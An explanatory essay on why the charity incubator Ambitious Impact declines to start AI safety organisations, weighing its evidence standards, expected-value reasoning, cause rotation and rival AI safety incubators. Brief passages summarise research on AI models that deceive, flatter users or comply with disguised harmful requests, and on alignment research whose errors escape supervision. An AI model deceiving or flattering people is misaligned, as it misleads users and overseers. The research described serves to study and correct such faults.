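# Why Ambitious Impact incubates global health and animal charities and not AI safety organisations

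## What Ambitious Impact does and what it has said about AI

Ambitious Impact (AIM) is a London-based nonprofit that starts charities. It recruits would-be founders, offers them ideas that its researchers have examined, pairs them with a co-founder, trains them for two months and helps them get a first grant. Joey Savoie and Karolina Sarek co-founded it as Charity Entrepreneurship (CE), which is still the name of its main programme. Most of the resulting charities work on global health or farmed animal welfare. AIM has declined to incubate organisations that work on AI safety (technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems), although funders have offered it money to do so.

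That refusal is notable because AIM, unlike an ordinary development charity, came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find how to do the most good with given resources. People in EA usually sort the world's problems into broad cause areas, which most of the movement's large organisations group into three families: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks. AI safety belongs to the last family, and many in the movement now put it first. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from EA's best-known careers adviser, 80,000 Hours, puts risks from advanced AI at the top of its list, with examples such as humans losing control of autonomous systems and dictators using AI to concentrate power. 80,000 Hours estimates that only about 1,000 people work on keeping AI systems aligned and under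 control.

Some arguments for AI safety rest on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, and others rest on danger to people alive today. AIM could therefore object to longtermism without objecting to work on AI.

### From applicant to charity

AIM's research team first looks for interventions that would do a lot of good, that a new nonprofit could carry out, and that few others are already pursuing. In the first half of 2025, the team studied classic global health ideas and climate measures that would also benefit human health or animals, and made five new recommendations for founders starting in February 2026.

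One of the five, for example, would train workers at small brick kilns in South Asia, which cause an estimated 60,000 premature deaths a year through air pollution. Many owners have already converted to a cleaner design, but their workers do not run it well, and recent research suggests that training them cuts emissions by around 20%. Charity Entrepreneurship estimates from this that a new charity could avert a disability-adjusted life year (one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death) for between $150 and $320. The estimate may well be wrong, but a founder could find out fairly soon by measuring the smoke before and after the training.

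Applicants do not need prior knowledge of a charity idea's subject, such as kilns. The 2026 application form from Charity Entrepreneurship takes about an hour and includes agree-or-disagree questions, multiple-choice questions and short answers in which people can show their fit independently of their CV. In *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie*, a public question-and-answer session of September 2025, Savoie said that the co-founders are the best predictor of how a charity turns out, of everything AIM can track, including the choice of idea. Good co-founders solve problems, persist and care about impact. Academics have struggled in the programme while entrepreneurs have thrived, and Savoie said that AIM had once placed too much weight on experience in a particular field.

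Those who get in spend two months in training, during which they choose an idea and a co-founder. New charities can then receive up to $200,000 in seed funding, though the average grant is nearer £100,000. AIM continues to advise them.

The programme has produced more than 50 charities since 2018, and Ambitious Impact still gave the figure as 50 when it advertised for founders in the second half of 2026. By late 2025 it had paid out $3.6 million in seed grants, or roughly $70,000 per charity, and the charities had raised over $68 million. In a single announcement, AIM says its charities have reached more than 75 million people and also that they have reached more than 35 million. Savoie used the higher number in September 2025, so the lower one is probably out of date. In the same announcement, AIM describes the charities both as "reaching" a billion animals and as having the potential to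 improve a billion animals' lives, which is a much weaker claim.

Savoie estimates that about one in three of AIM's charities become leaders in their field, against perhaps one in ten of those started by others in the movement. Savoie acknowledged that part of the gap is reputation, since some funders prefer an AIM charity to an identical one from elsewhere. One in three is also well short of AIM's 2023 target, which was to start about ten charities a year and have 75% of them grow into field leaders (Savoie 2023, *EA organizations should have a transparent scope*). The same source lists about 16 full-time staff and, judging by the shares given, a budget of around £1.5 million.

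### What AIM said about causes before 2023

AIM began with global health and farmed animals, partly out of caution about its own method. In Charity Entrepreneurship's 2021 *What Areas Are the Most Promising to Start New EA Meta Charities*, AIM explained that it had wanted to test the incubation model in "more measurable areas" before trying others. After two programmes, it felt confident enough to add "EA meta" to its causes. This is effective altruism's term for charities that support other charities or the movement itself.

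By then AIM also had a general account of how it chose causes. Charity Entrepreneurship's *How CE Selects Cause Areas*, last updated in December 2021, does not mention AI. In it, AIM endorsed the EA movement's consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, but gave more weight to evidence than "most in the EA movement". It would rotate through causes, because each has only so many good founders and ideas in a given year. It would also consider causes that nobody in EA had yet discovered, provided their best ideas could match its best ideas in global health and animal welfare. None of this rules out AI safety, but it suggests that an AI safety proposal would have to satisfy AIM's emphasis on evidence and compete with its best ideas in other causes.

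AIM first commented explicitly on AI on 30 May 2022, in Charity Entrepreneurship's *The Cause Areas CE is Focusing On* (2022). It listed six causes it had worked on and could return to, four new ones it was considering, and three it was unlikely to work on in the future: artificial intelligence, climate change and companion animals.

AIM gave no separate reason for any of the three. It said in general terms that it valued tight feedback loops and claims that evidence could refute, put the burden of proof on whoever made an extraordinary claim, and was wary of expected-value calculations based on little evidence. (Expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability.) AI safety might easily fall short of these standards, but it is only an inference that AIM listed it for that reason. Companion animals were on the same list, so a cause's inclusion need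 not have meant that its evidence was too speculative.

The list could also change. It had included climate change, but climate was back in the programme by early 2026, when AIM was recruiting founders for ideas like the brick kilns. It returned through measures whose benefits to health or to animals AIM could estimate in its usual way. A similar reversal on AI would require an AI safety project with results that a small charity could observe within a few years.

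AIM was open to at least one topic that longtermists care about. In the same statement, it named "health security/biosecurity" as a possible new cause, and marked it as the only one of the four on which work was under way. People in EA often group biosecurity with AI because an engineered pandemic might also threaten humanity's survival. But preparing for pandemics also makes sense on ordinary public health grounds, and AIM's use of the term "health security" hints that it had these grounds in mind.

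Unfamiliarity does not explain the decision either. Sam Hilton, AIM's research director in this period, also coordinated a British parliamentary group on future generations and was affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, as the hosts note in Hear This Idea's *Sam Hilton on Charity Entrepreneurship, Exploratory Altruism, and Longtermist Policy*.

### The exchange of October 2023

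The fullest public explanation is a pair of short comments on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. On 4 October 2023, in *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?*, Yanni argued that the field had many talented people and perhaps a hundredth of the jobs they would need. Yanni thought the people it turned away would probably not move to other good causes, and some might end up making AI systems more powerful. Yanni therefore asked who would help start more AI safety organisations.

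Savoie replied within two hours. He wrote that AIM was not short of money and did not think it would work on AI in the future, "regardless of available funding in the space". He said funders had offered AIM money for AI work many times, but did not name them or say how much they had offered. He linked to AIM's writing on how it prioritises causes, named several other organisations that had tried to do what Yanni wanted, and suggested that the interesting question was why they had not produced more.

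This answer is clear about whether AIM would do it and rules out money as the explanation, but it is less clear about why. Others have tried to incubate AI safety organisations, with modest results, which might be a reason to stay away or to step in. Two days later, a second commenter, Elliot Davies, asked whether it was fair to say that Savoie had listed plenty of reasons without stating what Davies thought was the real one, that Savoie doubted AI safety was an important area to work on.

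Savoie replied that none of AIM's staff, himself included, identified AI as their top cause area. He said the team's reasons varied but clustered around "something close to epistemic scepticism", and that his own view was in line with this. The phrase refers to doubt about how much anyone can know in such a field, especially about large estimates that rest on little evidence.

Davies objected that a cause can be important without being anyone's top cause, and asked whether Savoie, as an individual, believed that AI safety was an important area for people in EA to work on. Savoie did not answer in the thread. His silence is weak evidence of his view, since people abandon Forum threads for all sorts of reasons, but it leaves his position unclear. Everything he wrote to Yanni is consistent with thinking AI safety is a mistake or with ranking it a close second to global health.

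Savoie linked the 0% figure to a table, most likely the chart of priorities in his post on transparent scope, where a note describes all the numbers as rough approximations. The staff was also small and self-selected, since people who think AI is the world's most pressing problem have little reason to apply to an organisation that starts health and animal charities. The figure is therefore partly a result of AIM's choice of causes, which makes it a weak independent reason for that choice.

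AIM stood far from some other parts of the effective altruism (EA) movement on AI. *What do staff at CEA believe?* reports an anonymous survey, taken in April 2023, of staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate organisation that runs the EA Forum and many of EA's conferences. Of the 30 who answered the relevant question, 26 chose AI as a key priority for EA. This is not comparable with AIM's figure, because respondents could choose as many causes as they liked and the median respondent chose five. A closer match is the statement that AI is the single biggest issue facing humanity, which 13 people ticked, or more than two in five, compared with none at AIM.

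### Training for Good

AIM has launched one organisation that went on to work on AI, though not by design. In *Ambitious Impact launches a for-profit accelerator*, Yanni complained that AIM had moved into business start-ups before helping to build the AI safety field. One commenter found this unsurprising, since all of AIM's charities had been in global development or animal welfare. Another pointed out that AIM had incubated Training for Good, which by then ran two AI-related fellowships.

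Training for Good was one of the EA meta charities. According to the same commenter, it started with no focus on AI, global health or animals. It chose its direction later, so the case is poor evidence that AIM ever made an exception for AI safety. It does show that AIM has the most influence over a charity's subject matter at the start, when it recommends the idea, and that a charity with a general purpose such as training can end up in a field its incubator would not have picked.

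### New leadership and the rounds of 2026

Savoie stepped down as chief executive at the end of November 2025. AIM (2025) announced that Samantha Kagel, then its chief programs officer, would succeed him on 1 December. In a note published with the announcement, Kagel promised to build on the founders' work and did not mention AI. A search turned up no statement on AI safety as a cause from her or the rest of the new executive team.

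Charity Entrepreneurship's *About CE* lists Savoie and Sarek as still on the board of trustees, which suggests continuity. It also lists Ezra Hausdorff, who helps AIM's existing charities to grow and is the founder and director of the Heron AI Security Initiative, which works on the security of advanced AI systems. Hausdorff's role at Heron is a small sign of change. It does not amount to an AIM policy, but it is a reason not to assume that the 0% from 2023 still describes the staff in 2026.

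The programme itself is better evidence of where AIM's priorities lie. In 2026 it scheduled three rounds for the first time:

- February to April: animal welfare, global health and wellbeing, and climate measures with benefits for health or animals
- June and July: ways to increase the impact of philanthropy
- September and October: global health and wellbeing

AI safety was not the theme of any of them, and AIM has reserved the next round, in February 2027, for animals alone.

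## Why AIM distrusts large but uncertain estimates

Savoie explained his "epistemic scepticism" at greater length in April 2023, about six months before the Forum exchange, in *Should you become a charity entrepreneur?* (2023), an interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast. They were discussing longtermism and did not mention AI safety by name, so it is an inference, though an easy one, that the same argument is behind AIM's decision about AI.

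### Savoie's argument

Savoie told Greenberg that he accepts longtermism's moral premise that people in the far future matter, but worries about the evidence. Greenberg gave the usual argument that the future may contain vast numbers of people, so even a 0.1% chance of improving their prospects has an enormous expected value (EV). Savoie replied that he does not find a large but highly uncertain EV compelling. He would want to know how confident anyone can be of affecting a narrow set of outcomes, and how well earlier attempts to shape the future had gone. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a paper in the philosophy journal Synthese, examines a similar worry, that far-future effects are so hard to predict that near-term considerations mainly determine the EV of what we do now.

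Savoie treats EV as "one tool of many". He named two others, expert opinion and a model that scores an option on several factors and adds the scores. Adding bounded scores instead of multiplying them prevents one enormous guess from outweighing everything else. In his view, an option should look solid on at least 80% of the tools, which means all three if there are only three. But he also gave a looser test, which is to reject an option with a high EV if it looks bad on every other tool. AI safety might fail the stricter test but pass the looser one, because some expert opinion favours it.

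He also has an "evidentiary threshold", and a claim that falls short of it counts for nothing, however large its estimated EV. In his September 2025 question-and-answer session, Savoie described a gentler rule, under which a large enough estimate could still count despite weak evidence. He said he would not trade away "true" EV, but he doubts that models capture it, and he discounts their estimates according to how uncertain they are. His reason was that uncertain effects tend to look less dramatic, and closer to nothing, as evidence arrives.

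Large estimates are likely to shrink on closer study. Suppose a researcher makes rough estimates for a hundred projects and picks the highest. That project is probably good, but errors probably also inflated its estimate. Joey Savoie listed this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, among EV's known problems in a forum comment. *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* argues that speculative estimates also often rest on chains of uncertain premises, so new information can upset several steps at once. Savoie tells AIM's charities to prefer a model with five well-cited inputs to one with 45 inputs, half of them guesses.

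Feedback normally exposes such errors. Savoie made this point about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that was a major funder of effective altruism before it collapsed in November 2022. He said that work with good feedback loops catches problems early, and that without them problems build up until there is a major crash. FTX is a poor example, since better accounting and governance might have caught its problems. AIM's own record is a better example, because Savoie estimates that only about a third of its charities become leaders in their field, and nobody could tell which ones without seeing their results.

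Savoie is willing to risk failure because he thinks the occasional great success justifies it. When a charity fails, its two founders lose about two years of their time and donors lose perhaps half a million dollars.

### How an uncertain estimate shrinks

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donors should combine any rough estimate with a prior, meaning what they expected before seeing the estimate. A small calculation shows how this works, using illustrative numbers, not AIM's model.

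Compare each project with a typical one on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means typical, 1 means ten times better and 2 means a hundred times better. Assume that the true values of projects form a bell curve around 0 with spread s0, and that an estimate m has a typical error of se. The best guess after combining the two is:

adjusted estimate = m × s0² / (s0² + se²)

Now take two projects. Someone estimates, mostly by guesswork, that the first is 100 times better than typical, and could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 (m = 2, se = 2). Good trials suggest that the second is 5 times better, give or take a factor of two (m = 0.7, se = 0.3). If s0 is 0.5, about two-thirds of all projects lie within a factor of three of the typical one. The first project then keeps only 6% of its score, while the second keeps 74%. If s0 is 2, so that two-thirds of projects lie within a factor of 100, the order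 reverses:

| Original estimate | Projects differ little (s0 = 0.5) | Projects differ a lot (s0 = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times better, very uncertain | 1.3 times better | 10 times better |
| 5 times better, well tested | 3.3 times better | 4.8 times better |

The switch comes at an s0 of about 1.4. Two people who agree about the quality of the evidence for a project can therefore disagree about whether to fund it, because they disagree about how much projects, or whole causes, can differ. Savoie told Greenberg that causes can differ by a lot but that people exaggerate many of the differences, which implies a fairly small s0. But in its 2026 announcement of a round for animal charities, AIM describes impact as "power-lawed", which means that a few charities achieve far more than the rest. The two views are compatible if most of the variation is within causes, but AIM cannot dismiss an estimate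 merely for being large.

The example also favours Savoie's view in one respect, because the adjusted figures are medians. An average would give weight to the small chance that the uncertain project is thousands of times better than a typical one. With the smaller s0, the averages are about 2.5 for the uncertain project and 3.9 for the tested one, so the tested one is still ahead. With the larger s0, they are about 2,000 and 6. Nearly all of that 2,000 comes from the far end of an assumed curve, where there are no observations. Savoie would ignore it, and his critics think this is a mistake.

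### The case for the large estimate

A set of simple models on the EA Forum tries to estimate what one more AI safety worker achieves. Its unit is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe. All the models assume that the risk from AI is above 20%, and they differ in how they share out the credit for reducing it:

- **Diminishing returns:** a workforce of ideal size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, with each new person adding less than the last. One more career averts 49 microdooms.
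- **Unequal talent:** the 350 people then in the field are lowering the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them account for 90% of this. The median worker averts 31 microdooms and the average worker 286.
- **Linear growth:** expanding from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 points. One more career averts 10 microdooms.

With 8 billion people alive, one microdoom is worth about 8,000 present lives. GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so they would need $40 million to match it. Even on the lowest of the three models, a career in AI safety would be worth $400 million in donations to those charities. If employing that person costs $100,000 a year for forty years, or $4 million, the money does 100 times as much good as donating it to them.

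This calculation counts no future people, so Savoie's doubts about guesswork apply to it even though his doubts about predicting the distant future do not. Each model assumes how much risk the whole field removes and divides that total among its workers. In the linear model, for example, 10 percentage points shared among 9,650 new workers comes to about 10 in a million each. If the true total were 0.1 percentage points, the hundredfold advantage would disappear. The models also do not allow for AI safety work that increases the risk.

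Someone who favours AI safety can accept all this and still object to Savoie's threshold. Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, so being 99% confident in a model on which little is at stake is little reason to dismiss them. One credible model that implies enormous stakes is enough, unless an equally credible possibility cancels it out. On this view, applying an evidentiary threshold wrongly treats poorly supported claims as certainly false.

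This objection is powerful, but it depends on AI safety having a very large potential advantage. A 1% chance of doing a hundred times as much good as GiveWell's top charities is worth no more, in expectation, than funding those charities. To put AI safety far ahead, its supporters need more than 1% confidence in the linear model, a more generous model, or to count the value of future generations. Counting future generations would again require the long-range predictions that Savoie distrusts.

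Thorstad (2025), in *The nontrivial probability gambit*, replies that the 1% itself needs evidence. People can invent any number of dramatic claims about the far future, and most of these contradict each other, so most must have tiny probabilities. Nobody should give 1% to the hypothesis that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, however bad that would be. Small probabilities also multiply, so an argument that relies on a 1% chance at three separate steps has one chance in a million of being right. Chappell answers that the 1% was meant to illustrate how EV works, and that some far-future claims are much more credible than the one about carols. Chappell also accepts that people can give a claim a negligible probability when they sincerely think the evidence warrants it.

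A threshold is a sensible defence against made-up claims, but it is harder to justify for AI safety if researchers can observe AI systems misbehaving and test ways to stop it.

### What AI safety researchers can measure

AI agents can, to some extent, correct known alignment faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, received its scores on three to five tests, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also beat the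 best ideas of 28 human researchers on all seven faults the humans attempted, although the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

This part of AI safety does have feedback loops, and few health charities could get feedback this fast. Chen and colleagues also address the optimizer's curse. They warn that the winning score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the unseen test provides a check on it.

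But nobody has measured how far a better deception score in a small model lowers the chance of disaster. Chen and colleagues describe their tests as only proxies for misbehaviour in actual use, and they did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A charity that trains brick kiln workers also has to infer its effect on deaths from a proxy, smoke, but epidemiologists have studied that link for decades. A new charity may also add least in the measurable part of AI safety. Chen and Kirchner worked on the study at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and each agent cost about $4 an hour to run.

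*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied a task closer to AIM's own, choosing between proposals before anyone has results. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, agreement was 49% overall and reached 68% only for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence.

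To build a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. The best AI model matched 60% of them.

This should worry an incubator, because AIM's researchers would struggle to recommend any AI safety idea if experts cannot agree on which ones are good. However, a commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the experts had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. Global health experts might disagree just as much when judging that quickly, and the study doesn't compare the two fields. But in global health, a founder can often settle the disagreement later by running a trial.

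Some AI safety researchers share Savoie's worry about hidden errors. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could look compelling yet contain critical errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice, leaving developers confident that an unsafe system was safe. Their argument is only about automated research, but they think the danger arises because important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise. AIM's scepticism is therefore strongest for the highest-stakes work and weakest for known faults with good tests.

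### Thin evidence among AIM's own charities

AIM does not always demand strong evidence from its own charities. One of them, the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), presses governments to regulate lead paint. A founder cannot run a trial of a national campaign in advance, and if a law passes, someone has to judge whether it would have passed anyway. AIM has also proposed that founders start a charity to raise more money for alternative proteins. In the 2025 session, a prospective applicant asked why this would do more good than a donation to the Good Food Institute, which already works in the field. Savoie replied that competition is healthy, that donors find it hard to restrict a gift to one part of a large charity, and that AIM's charities often do things for about half the price. The applicant pointed out that these were general arguments for small organisations, and still wondered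 what evidence there was for this particular idea.

AIM will go further in February 2027, when its round for animal charities will mostly offer "frontier problems" in place of worked-out interventions. These are large problems that look solvable but for which the founders must find the solution. AIM says frankly that animal welfare has far fewer well-evidenced interventions than global health, once one leaves out those that others are already pursuing extensively. Its researchers are sifting through more than 100 problems, and the factors they consider include:

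- how much good a solution could do
- whether the economics allow for cost-effective solutions
- how strong the underlying evidence is
- who would support or oppose a solution, and whether regulators enforce the rules
- whether several plausible solutions are already in sight

After the core programme, founders get three paid months, plus a grant for their costs, to explore the problem and test ideas before they ask for seed funding. Founders who already know what they want to build can ask sooner.

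An AI safety problem could do well on most of this list. The potential scale is large, funders are willing to pay, and researchers have plenty of solutions to try. Evidence is one of five factors, and AIM does not describe it as a minimum requirement. The lack of proven interventions therefore no longer distinguishes AI safety from animal welfare.

AIM's best reply is that not knowing the solution is different from not being able to tell whether it worked. One of its examples is bringing in-ovo sexing to large egg producers in Asia. This technology identifies male embryos before they hatch, so that producers need not kill male chicks. A founder might not know how to persuade the producers, but billions of chicks are dying now, and anyone can count the producers who switch. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which came out of AIM's programme in 2021, can likewise count the producers that use its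 electrical stunners. It estimates that 6.5 billion shrimps a year suffer less at the end of their lives as a result. It is possible to check whether a farm has a stunner, even though it is very uncertain how much a shrimp can suffer. If a charity tried to prevent an AI catastrophe and none happened, that would not show that its work had helped, because there might well have been no catastrophe anyway.

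This reply works for chicks and stunners, but less well for some of AIM's other examples, such as funding research on the welfare of young fish or placing experienced people from industry in animal organisations. Any benefit to animals would come years later, through other people's decisions, much like the benefits of AI safety research and training. AIM could count the papers and placements, but so could an AI safety charity. AIM therefore needs a reason other than measurability to accept the fish research and refuse the AI research. The most obvious reason is that fish are already suffering on farms, while an AI catastrophe is still a forecast.

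## How limits on founders, ideas and funding shape AIM's choice of causes

Another reason AIM's leaders spread their charities over several causes is that any single cause soon runs short of good founders. Joey Savoie makes this argument in *Cause Plurality vs Cause Prioritization* (2024) and adds that nobody can reliably tell which of the top causes is best. He thinks most of the charity world compares causes too little, and that EA often goes too far the other way. He would rather support about five top causes than one, an approach he calls cause plurality.

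### Why AIM works on several causes

Savoie thinks some charities are easy to compare, such as two malaria charities that both try to stop children dying. He would also rank donkey sanctuaries below many other charities, since few people would argue that a donkey matters far more than a cow, and other animals cost much less to help. Comparing health with income is harder. GiveWell decides how to weight them by surveying donors, recipients and its staff, and with its current weights it recommends no charities that mainly raise incomes. Savoie thinks an evaluator could reasonably count income four times as heavily and recommend quite different charities. He regards comparing shrimp welfare with malaria nets as close to impossible, because people also have to decide whether shrimps are sentient and how to weigh a high estimate of impact against strong evidence.

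James Snowden, who has worked on comparing mental health charities with life-saving ones, agreed with almost all of this in a comment on Savoie's post. But he worried about a tendency to combine many "plausible" assumptions without defending them as best guesses. He wanted somebody to argue that income should count four times as much, not just that it might. This is a fair criticism, because with enough plausible assumptions almost any two causes could look equally good. Rethink Priorities, an EA research organisation, attempted the broader comparison in 2026 with a cross-cause model. People who use such a model have to state their best guesses on questions it can't settle, such as how much a shrimp matters, and can then see which guesses change the ranking.

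Savoie's solution is to sort causes into tiers. He compares this to looking at mountains from far away, when it is hard to tell which of two is taller but easy to tell a mountain from a hill. On Clearer Thinking, he described AIM's "tier A" as causes whose best charities look about equally good on plausible views about ethics and evidence. AIM had by then worked on mental health and family planning as well as animals and global poverty.

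AIM rotates among its top-tier causes to avoid exhausting the founders, ideas and funders in any one of them. Savoie expects that if AIM started ten animal charities in a year, the weakest two would be far worse than the best two, and only a small minority would find long-term funding. He suspects that when a cause gets more than three to five new charities a year, they start competing for talent, money and mentors. However, the limits on animal charities had eased by 2026.

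Talent runs out first, because only so many very talented people care about any given cause, and the founders recruited after them fit it less well. Good ideas run out more slowly, but an incubator that started five mental health charities a year would soon be down to its 20th-best idea.

Suppose, for illustration, that each further charity in a cause does 70% as much good as the one before. The tenth charity then does about 4% (0.7⁹) as much good as the first. A first charity in another cause would do more good than this tenth one, unless the favoured cause's first charity did about 25 times as much good as the other's.

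Savoie sets a much higher bar, saying the tenth charity might still win if its cause were better "by a factor of thousands", though he calls the claim that any cause is that much better bold and unsupported. In the example, the break-even point reaches 1,000 only if each charity does less than half as much good as the one before. If each does 80% as much, it is about 7. Savoie's examples also do not test his claim where it matters most, because they cover health, income, mental health and animals but not AI or the far future, where people in EA argue for enormous differences.

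On the podcast, Savoie said he would favour some plurality of causes even without diminishing returns. He likes the idea of a moral parliament, in which a person gives seats to several ethical views and lets the views with fewer seats decide the issues most important to them. He also thinks EA may not have found the best cause yet, since it arrived at its present ones largely through history and circumstance. He thinks a movement devoted to one cause for years would struggle to switch.

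### What follows for AI

The same reasoning supports trying AI safety. Suppose AIM starts ten charities a year, five in health and five for animals, and the best in each cause does one unit of good. If each further charity in a cause does 70% as much good as the one before, the ten together do about 5.5 units. If AI safety were an equally good third cause, splitting the ten charities four, three and three among the causes would raise the total to 6.9, about a quarter more.

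The fifth health charity does only 0.24 units of good, so AIM should replace it with a first AI safety charity if that charity would do more than about a quarter as much good as the best health charity.

Limits on founders, ideas and funding can therefore explain why AIM would not start ten AI safety charities a year, but they can explain why it starts none only if AIM thinks AI safety falls well short of its top tier. The main reason its leaders have given for thinking so is their doubt about the evidence.

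Savoie's other arguments for plurality do not exclude AI either. A moral parliament would probably have a few members who put preventing extinction first. Snowden said he would push EA towards more plurality between farmed animals, global health and global catastrophic risks (including AI) because he felt "swamped by uncertainty" when comparing them.

The example leaves out two factors. AIM would have to pay for new research and find new mentors before it could start even one AI safety charity. Returns also diminish with each organisation added to a field, whoever starts it, and AI safety already has many. How much good AIM's first AI safety charity did would depend on what other incubators had already achieved and on whether AIM was good at this work.

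### Earlier attempts

In his 2023 reply to Yanni, Savoie also named Rethink Priorities, Impact Academy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project. To explain their modest output, he recommended that project's post-mortem, *What we learned from a year incubating longtermist entrepreneurship* (2021), and an AIM post on why incubators are difficult to start.

That project ran from April 2020 to May 2021 with funding from Open Philanthropy, a large EA grantmaker, and covered AI, biosecurity and other longtermist work. Its three leaders found plenty of interest but few people who were ready to start something. More than 250 people answered their surveys, but fewer than 25 of them had a strong record in both longtermism and entrepreneurship.

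Ten people joined a part-time fellowship. Funders made offers to three of the seven teams that finished it, but only one person accepted, receiving $53,000 to study practical measures such as cleaner air and preparing for earthquakes or nuclear war. The staff also tried to find founders for 15 promising ideas. They assessed candidates for only one, because most of the others needed more work or lost their advisers' support.

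The project closed mainly because one leader took another job, another went to graduate school and the third did not want to continue alone. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that longtermist incubation cannot work, and the leaders thought at least one organisation should probably be doing it. But they wanted specialised incubators, and said they would be concerned about an AI incubator whose leaders had no AI experience. Savoie and Yanni could both reasonably cite this advice, Savoie for keeping AIM out of the field and Yanni for having someone else enter it.

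Rethink Priorities then tried to incubate AI projects specifically. Ben Snodin, who led the team, said it began in April 2023 with about 300 project ideas, seriously considered 19 and looked for founders for four. By December it was about to launch one organisation, which would prepare students for careers in US policy, and was itself running a project on AI advocacy.

Snodin estimated very roughly that five such staff could launch two projects a year, or 0.4 per staff member. AIM's 2023 target was higher, at about 0.6 charities per staff member. The gap is fairly small given that AIM had five more years of practice, although neither number measures how good the organisations were.

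Rethink Priorities nevertheless moved away from incubation. Snodin found that funders were more sceptical, and suitable founders scarcer, than expected. Many good ideas did not need a new organisation, because an existing team could take them on. Projects also tended to need founders who knew about AI risk and had good contacts in the field, which ruled out many experienced entrepreneurs. Even so, Snodin's list of promising approaches that the team had not tested included an AIM-style programme, in which a cohort of founders train together and try out possible co-founders.

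AIM was better placed than Rethink Priorities to raise money. Some funders doubted that Snodin's team at Rethink Priorities had the right experience to run an incubator, which helped to stop the project. AIM, by contrast, had been turning down money for AI work, and its reputation might have overcome such doubts.

### AI safety incubators by 2026

Catalyze Impact, an AI safety incubator, has since filled part of the gap. It ran its first programme in London in the winter of 2024–25. Catalyze Impact (2025) reports that the programme had over 200 applicants and incubated 11 organisations, whose work ranges from tools for controlling AI systems to hardware security. Participants said that the programme had either made their organisation possible or sped it up by an average of 11 months.

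That estimate comes from grateful founders who could not know what they would have done otherwise, but some of the organisations raised money soon afterwards. Catalyze Impact highlights three: Luthien, which raised nearly $190,000, Coordinal Research, which raised $110,000, and Wiser Human, which raised $15,000.

One of the three, Coordinal Research, has already failed. It wanted to build a platform on which a researcher could describe an AI safety experiment and have software run it and write it up. Ronak Mehta, a co-founder, had said he could not imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze. In its May 2026 post-mortem, Coordinal blamed its failure on trying to do too much with too little, "with a little too much ego". One failure among 11 is not a bad result, given that Savoie expected about one in five of AIM's own charities to shut down.

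Founders of AI safety organisations can also get help from several other programmes:

- **Seldon Labs** runs an accelerator in San Francisco for companies that work on AI security and assurance. Seldon Labs says that its first group raised over $10 million. When someone asked how much of this was due to the accelerator, it claimed at least $565,000 of direct investment and the success of one company's funding round.
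- **Constellation**, a research centre in Berkeley, offers three to six founding teams a six-month residency. Constellation has no curriculum, so teams spend the time building their organisations.
- **Halcyon Futures** makes grants and incubates both companies and nonprofits. Its founder's profile on Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* page says that in two years it helped to launch more than 20 organisations, which then raised over $300 million.

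Halcyon's figures are about $15 million raised per organisation, against about $1.4 million for each of AIM's charities. They are a founder's own claims, and may include organisations that would have done well anyway. Money raised is also a poor measure of risk reduced. But if the figures are even roughly right, lack of money is no longer a general obstacle to starting an organisation in this area, and AIM's £100,000 grants would matter less there than in animal welfare.

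AI safety may still be short of founders. Catalyze calls them the bottleneck, and in 2026 Kairos and Constellation wrote that competent generalists, including founders and people who can run organisations, are among the field's largest talent gaps. Both have programmes to promote, but the people they describe are the kind AIM is used to finding.

### Would AIM's strengths carry over?

AIM's selection process favours entrepreneurs. In September 2025 someone asked Savoie to choose between a researcher with no entrepreneurial skills and an entrepreneur with no research skills. He picked the entrepreneur because AIM's staff have already done most of the research on the ideas that founders choose.

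This division of labour is harder to copy in AI safety, where an organisation's main product is often research. Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argues that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who build organisations, and several people raised this difficulty in reply. One commenter wrote that AI safety founders constantly have to make difficult judgments with no mentor to defer to, and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. They struggled to think of a successful AI safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Another person asked whether Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, had such a co-founder when it started.

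There is a good case on the other side. The forum user An1lam, commenting on the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's post-mortem, pointed out that the founders of successful EA organisations such as GiveWell had often never founded anything similar before. Requiring experience in both longtermism and entrepreneurship would have excluded them. Kidd rejects the idea that great founders do not need help, citing the companies that came out of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator.

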